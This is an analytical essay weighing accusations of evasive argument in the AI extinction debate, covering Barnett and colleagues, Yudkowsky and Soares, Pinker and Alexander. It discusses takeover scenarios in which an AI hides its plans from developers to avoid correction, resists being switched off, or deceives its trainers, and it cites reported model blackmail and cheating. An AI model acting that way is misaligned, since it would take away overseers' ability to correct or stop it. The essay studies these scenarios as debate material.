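Matthew Barnett, whose 2023 post began the dispute over value specification, returned to the subject in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written with two colleagues from Mechanize, their AI company. They have a stake in the answer, since critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They chose the book because they consider it the closest thing to a canonical text. They report that its main chapter on misalignment contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about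 an invented AI company, and "effectively zero" empirical research. They count none of the supplement's six groups of cases as support.

Their reason is that the behaviour is human, since Hitler was a person and people also flatter, cheat and blackmail. They add that such behaviour is rare among the millions of daily conversations with AIs.

The first point is weaker than it looks, because language models learn from human writing, and even one with very strange goals would probably misbehave in ways that sound human. The style of the misbehaviour is therefore poor evidence either for or against alien drives. One reader of the essay added that an AI need not be alien to be dangerous, since a single selfish human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster.

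The point about rarity is better. Six groups of incidents, picked from an enormous number of conversations, show that models sometimes behave badly, but not how often. Barnett and colleagues don't give a rate either.

Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. That is reasonable, but if they count misbehaviour as support for their theory, they have to accept that its absence would have counted against it. Suppose someone gives even odds to the alien-drives theory and the theory that niceness is easy, and thinks a list of misbehaviour like theirs had a 90% chance of appearing under the first and a 60% chance under the second. Seeing the list should raise that person's confidence in alien drives from 50% to 60%, whereas a clean record would have lowered it to 20%.

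Barnett and colleagues call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. The phrase is careful, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods and everyone was still alive decades later. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can find this out safely in advance.

But the critics also say that the theory would "most naturally predict" that we would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. The two criticisms would be consistent if the critics showed that Yudkowsky and Soares once predicted open plotting by weak models and later limited the claim to superintelligence. The critics' essay cites no such prediction. The book's distinction between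 before and after suggests instead that a weak AI would hide its plans, since revealing them would only invite its developers to correct it.

The essay's accusation about the past has the same gap. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares respond to each new piece of evidence by arguing that their theories were always compatible with it. They say the two men are either reinterpreting their old claims or made vague claims to begin with, and that the result is the same either way. But the difference matters for a charge of retreat, because an author who was vague in 2008 and is vague now has not changed position. Bensinger has also admitted that he and Yudkowsky failed to foresee language models, but that is different from predicting that such models would be impossible to control.

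Barnett and colleagues also make a theoretical argument. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They therefore think gradient descent is more like human learning than like evolution, and that developers mostly get what they train for. For example, they say a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably grow up to condemn it. They identify a real weakness in the comparison with evolution, but their example is awkward for them. Medieval Europe condemned lending at interest and its merchants still found ways to charge it, so teaching people to judge something wrong doesn't guarantee that they will avoid it.

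They also doubt that there will be a sharp line between before and after. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and they argue that AIs will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix problems. To argue that slow progress wouldn't help, the supplement compares AIs to captive dragons, which will "nod and then roast you" once they mature, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, although their own counterexample uses genetically enhanced superhumans, which don't exist either.

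Their real evidence is that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and patching the faults. This is good evidence about systems that people can still correct. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that the record has become less consistent since they wrote.

Readers defended the book in comments on a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One said that Yudkowsky had anticipated people who insist on a single kind of evidence. Another argued that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is enough reason to worry about future models that could carry it out. The same reader said that a demonstration in an artificial setting is meant to show plausibility, not proof. This is a sensible defence of worrying, but the claim that "everyone dies" needs much more than plausibility.

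The complaint about evidence is largely fair, because the six groups of cases fall far short of supporting "vanishingly unlikely". The verdict on the accusation that the authors reinterpret their old claims is "cannot be told", because the essay doesn't identify an old claim to compare with a new one. Barnett's more specific charges from 2023 already have their own verdicts.

### The charge about malign intentions

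In a November 2026 essay in the online magazine The Hinternet, the writer alleges "something at least close to a motte-and-bailey retreat" among AI "enthusiasts". The essayist uses that word for people in a state of fevered excitement, including Yudkowsky and Soares. According to the essayist, these enthusiasts used to predict that AI systems would develop malign intentions towards people, but in the past two years or so they have begun to insist that it makes no difference whether AI has intentions at all.

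The second half of the charge has textual support. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person, "wants" to win, and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary."

The first half is the problem. In his 2008 chapter for the Oxford volume on global risks, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. His 2003 mailing-list message comes nearest to predicting malice because it describes hostile AIs, but those AIs were devoted to making paperclips. In the 2025 book, the deaths are a side effect. Singal, an outsider to the dispute, also reports that the doomers have long argued that an AI could kill us without malice.

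Soares talks about AI in mental terms. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he said that one misbehaving AI "in some sense knows" what its users want and does something else anyway. He suggested thinking of modern AIs as something like a strange alien organism. This language comes close to ascribing purposes to them, but it doesn't ascribe ill will.

The essayist also makes an argument that doesn't depend on who said what. It matters for prediction, the essay claims, whether an AI is conscious and whether it really wants anything, and much of the book makes sense only if machines wake up. Shackel's method of substitution is a good way to check this. Replace "Stockfish wants to win" with "Stockfish reliably picks moves that lead to a win", and the conclusion that it will beat you still follows. But Stockfish doesn't try to stop its owner from closing the program. To get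 from chess to the end of the world, Yudkowsky and Soares need a system whose plans cover the real world, including what happens if people switch it off. That is a demanding condition, and a scorer should write it down, but it concerns what the system plans for and not whether it has experiences. (Consciousness could still matter in other ways. A machine that felt sympathy might treat us better.)

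The charge misreads Yudkowsky and Soares, because they didn't make the bold claim, and the supposedly new claim is at least as old as 2008. The essayist concedes that Yudkowsky was never "a hype-man for the imminent awakening of the machines". That concession removes much of the charge, since the essay also holds that only beings with real intentions can be malign. Other enthusiasts may have predicted malice, but anyone making the charge against them would have to name them.

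### The charge that "could" stands in for "likely"

A forum commenter has put the most common complaint in general terms, distinguishing the safe claim that advanced AI could be dangerous from the bold claim that doom is likely. The commenter says the safe claim requires little evidence and is equally true of meeting aliens or cloning people on a large scale. According to the commenter, many people who hold the bold claim say that technical arguments support it, such as the counting argument about scheming AIs. If their belief doesn't depend on those arguments, the commenter says, it is a mistake to debate the arguments as though it did.

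Someone replied that a person who hears that a flood is coming doesn't need to know hydrodynamics. They said it is more useful to know what the surrounding land is like and how sure the forecaster is about where the water will come from. This reply doesn't retreat to the weaker claim that a flood could happen, because those facts are evidence about how likely it is. But it doesn't refute the commenter's best point, which is that if people cite a technical argument for their confidence and the argument fails, they should either become less confident or explain what else they were relying on.

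Yudkowsky had ruled out the safe reading before the book appeared. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes his *Time* article, in which he calls everyone's death the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, and adds, "Not as in 'maybe possibly some remote chance'". He allows that people could in principle survive, with careful preparation and new scientific insights.

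Other people who warn about extinction make weaker claims. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* gives the estimate by Hubinger, now at Anthropic, and reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called it "not unreasonable" in September 2026. Bensinger and colleagues quote two earlier estimates by Hinton.

| Who | Claim | Period or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques |
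| Bensinger and colleagues | Extinction is the expected outcome | The same |
| Hinton, on what he would tell governments | 10% chance of extinction | The next 20 years |
| Hinton, in April 2024 | More than 50% risk | None given |
| Hubinger | More than 10% chance of extinction | The next decade |
| Scott Alexander | Between one in five and one in three, in different posts | None given |

The rows look further apart than they are, because only the first two assume that somebody builds superintelligence. A person might think there is a 95% chance that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence this way, but only a 30% chance that anyone will. They would then put the chance of this disaster at 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%, which is within Alexander's range. A critic who hears them give both figures at different times hasn't shown that they retreated to a weaker claim.

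Allies can still seem to support each other's claims more than they do. *The Problem* opens with the CAIS Statement and mentions that senior researchers widely endorsed it. That statement says only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The writers then give their own view that extinction is the expected outcome. A hurried reader might think the same researchers endorsed both claims. But the writers introduce the stronger one with "We believe" and later quote Hinton's 10% figure, so they aren't hiding the difference.

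Yudkowsky and Soares are not guilty of this charge, because they assert the bold version of their claim and keep asserting it. The verdict on the unnamed advocates is "cannot be told", as it was for the people in Cooper's conversations.

### Pinker's objections and his record

Critics' headlines can be as bold as the book's title. Chilson's article in *Reason* magazine is called *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, but he argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer thought experiments for an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. If he is right, they haven't proved that it is coming, which is a weaker conclusion than the headline's. *Prospect*'s headline is just as unqualified, although the article argues that the real counter-argument concerns the framing of the debate and not the probabilities. Editors often write headlines, so these are probably simplifications,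 but a reader who objects to the book's title for its confidence should object to them too.

Pinker's record goes further back, to a 2018 book in which he expressed scepticism about AI doom. In September 2026 Alexander, who had helped to popularise the motte-and-bailey idea, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates are a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with a paperclip maximizer that consumes our bodies as raw material.

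Part of Pinker's objection is that these scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He had said so before. In comments on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a reader quotes him mocking people for imagining that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers there replied that he had missed instrumental convergence, which gives an AI a reason to seek control without any lust for it. His objection therefore misreads what the classic authors claimed, in much the same way as the Hinternet essay does. He hasn't given up the objection. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduces a November interview with him by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

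A better objection is that the scenario assumes an AI that fanatically pursues one goal and cares about nothing else. An editorial note in IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on Pinker's letter, points out this assumption. The argument depends on it, and developers may never build such an AI.

According to the same report, which relies on an article in The Decoder, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. He thinks talk of doom doesn't help with any of this.

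Alexander replied to the letter with a list of Pinker's past doubts. According to Alexander, Pinker first thought further progress implausible in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could fail at problems such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker observed that AIs couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

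The 2022 exchange is the easiest to score. GPT-4 could add the trophies, so Alexander's prediction was right and Pinker's was wrong. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson broadly supports this account, recalling that Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

Pinker's 2023 remark is harder to score. Its bold reading, that the models would not get much better, was wrong. Whether its cautious reading holds depends on how we measure improvement, since index scores have arbitrary units and the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Alexander's summary, that Pinker seems to have thought it implausible at each stage that AI would get more intelligent, is stronger than that remark. Alexander also chose the quotations himself, so a fair score would need Pinker's other predictions.

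Pinker made the doubtful forecasts, and later models contradicted them. He then admitted that he had been wrong about what language models could do, rather than claiming that he had only ever meant something safer. His argument about domination was on record by 2022, so he didn't invent it afterwards to save his conclusion. He had also already complained about the reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprints a statement in which he called discussions of the AI threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, real AI and much else, and accused people of piling one dubious assumption on another.

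Pinker has openly revised his forecasts of AI progress. In 2022, according to Alexander, he doubted that larger models would improve because he thought intelligence was not a meaningful way to look at the problem. He repeated that argument in his 2026 letter. If it helped to produce a forecast that he now admits was too low, he should explain why it is still a good basis for the next one.

### Alexander's plain notion of intelligence

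In Pinker's version of the argument, doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can rise from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He holds that an intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He made a similar complaint in an email exchange that the writer Richard Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*.

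Alexander answers that he needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will be more intelligent than people. "My argument requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this," he writes. He uses the old spoof about whether machines could ever be larger than people to point out that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though "bigger" has some unclear cases.

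He cites evidence that abilities rise together. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. For AI, he points to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a given benchmark. He grants that AI is currently "spiky", better than people at many things and worse at others, but expects continued progress to lift even its weak areas above human level.

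This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can meaningfully call one AI smarter than another. It doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments, because a model can do well on every written test and still have to wait months for the result of a drug trial. Alexander is right that nobody has a compelling argument for placing the limit of progress just below human level, but by the same reasoning nobody has one for placing it far above. His guess that the next generation will beat the last does have the better record so far.

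The modest premise that AI will get smarter clearly isn't enough to show that it will cause extinction. Something can exceed us in one respect, as a cruise ship does in size, without endangering us. Alexander would also need premises about what a smarter AI would pursue and whether people could stop it. He offered the plain notion of intelligence as a reply to the first of Pinker's four arguments, which was about intelligence, and answered the others separately. A critic who accused him of defending "AI will get smarter" and then asserting "AI may well kill everyone" would be mistaking one sentence for his whole case. The premise gives even less support to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alexander doesn't endorse the title's claim and puts the odds of everyone dying at a third or less.

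In his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) turned to a bolder text, *AI 2027*. Alexander and others published this scenario in April 2025, and in one of its endings an AI releases biological weapons and kills nearly everyone. Since Alexander signed it, Pinker isn't attacking a weak man. However, he blurs the dates. He remarks that 2027, the authors' most likely year, is about six weeks away, but the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 can only be the year for some earlier step. A detailed story is also less likely than the general outcome it illustrates. Even if the scenario's dozen weapons and chemical trigger are far-fetched, extinction by some other route need not be equally far-fetched.

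Pinker is also unimpressed by Alexander's odds. Robbins (2026), in the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes him calling them "moods with decimal points". She gives Alexander's figure as 25% to 30%, and notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Pinker is right that no calculation produces such a number. Even so, the figure shows that Alexander's claim is much weaker than the book's, and it shows roughly where he and Pinker disagree.

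Suppose Alexander is 95% sure that AI will surpass people, and puts the chance that it kills everyone at 25%. If only an AI smarter than people could do it, he must think such an AI has about a 26% chance of killing everyone (0.25 / 0.95). Pinker's argument about the nature of intelligence challenges the 95% estimate, which each new model makes harder to dispute. Alexander needs more support for the 26% estimate, which Pinker challenges with his argument about domination.
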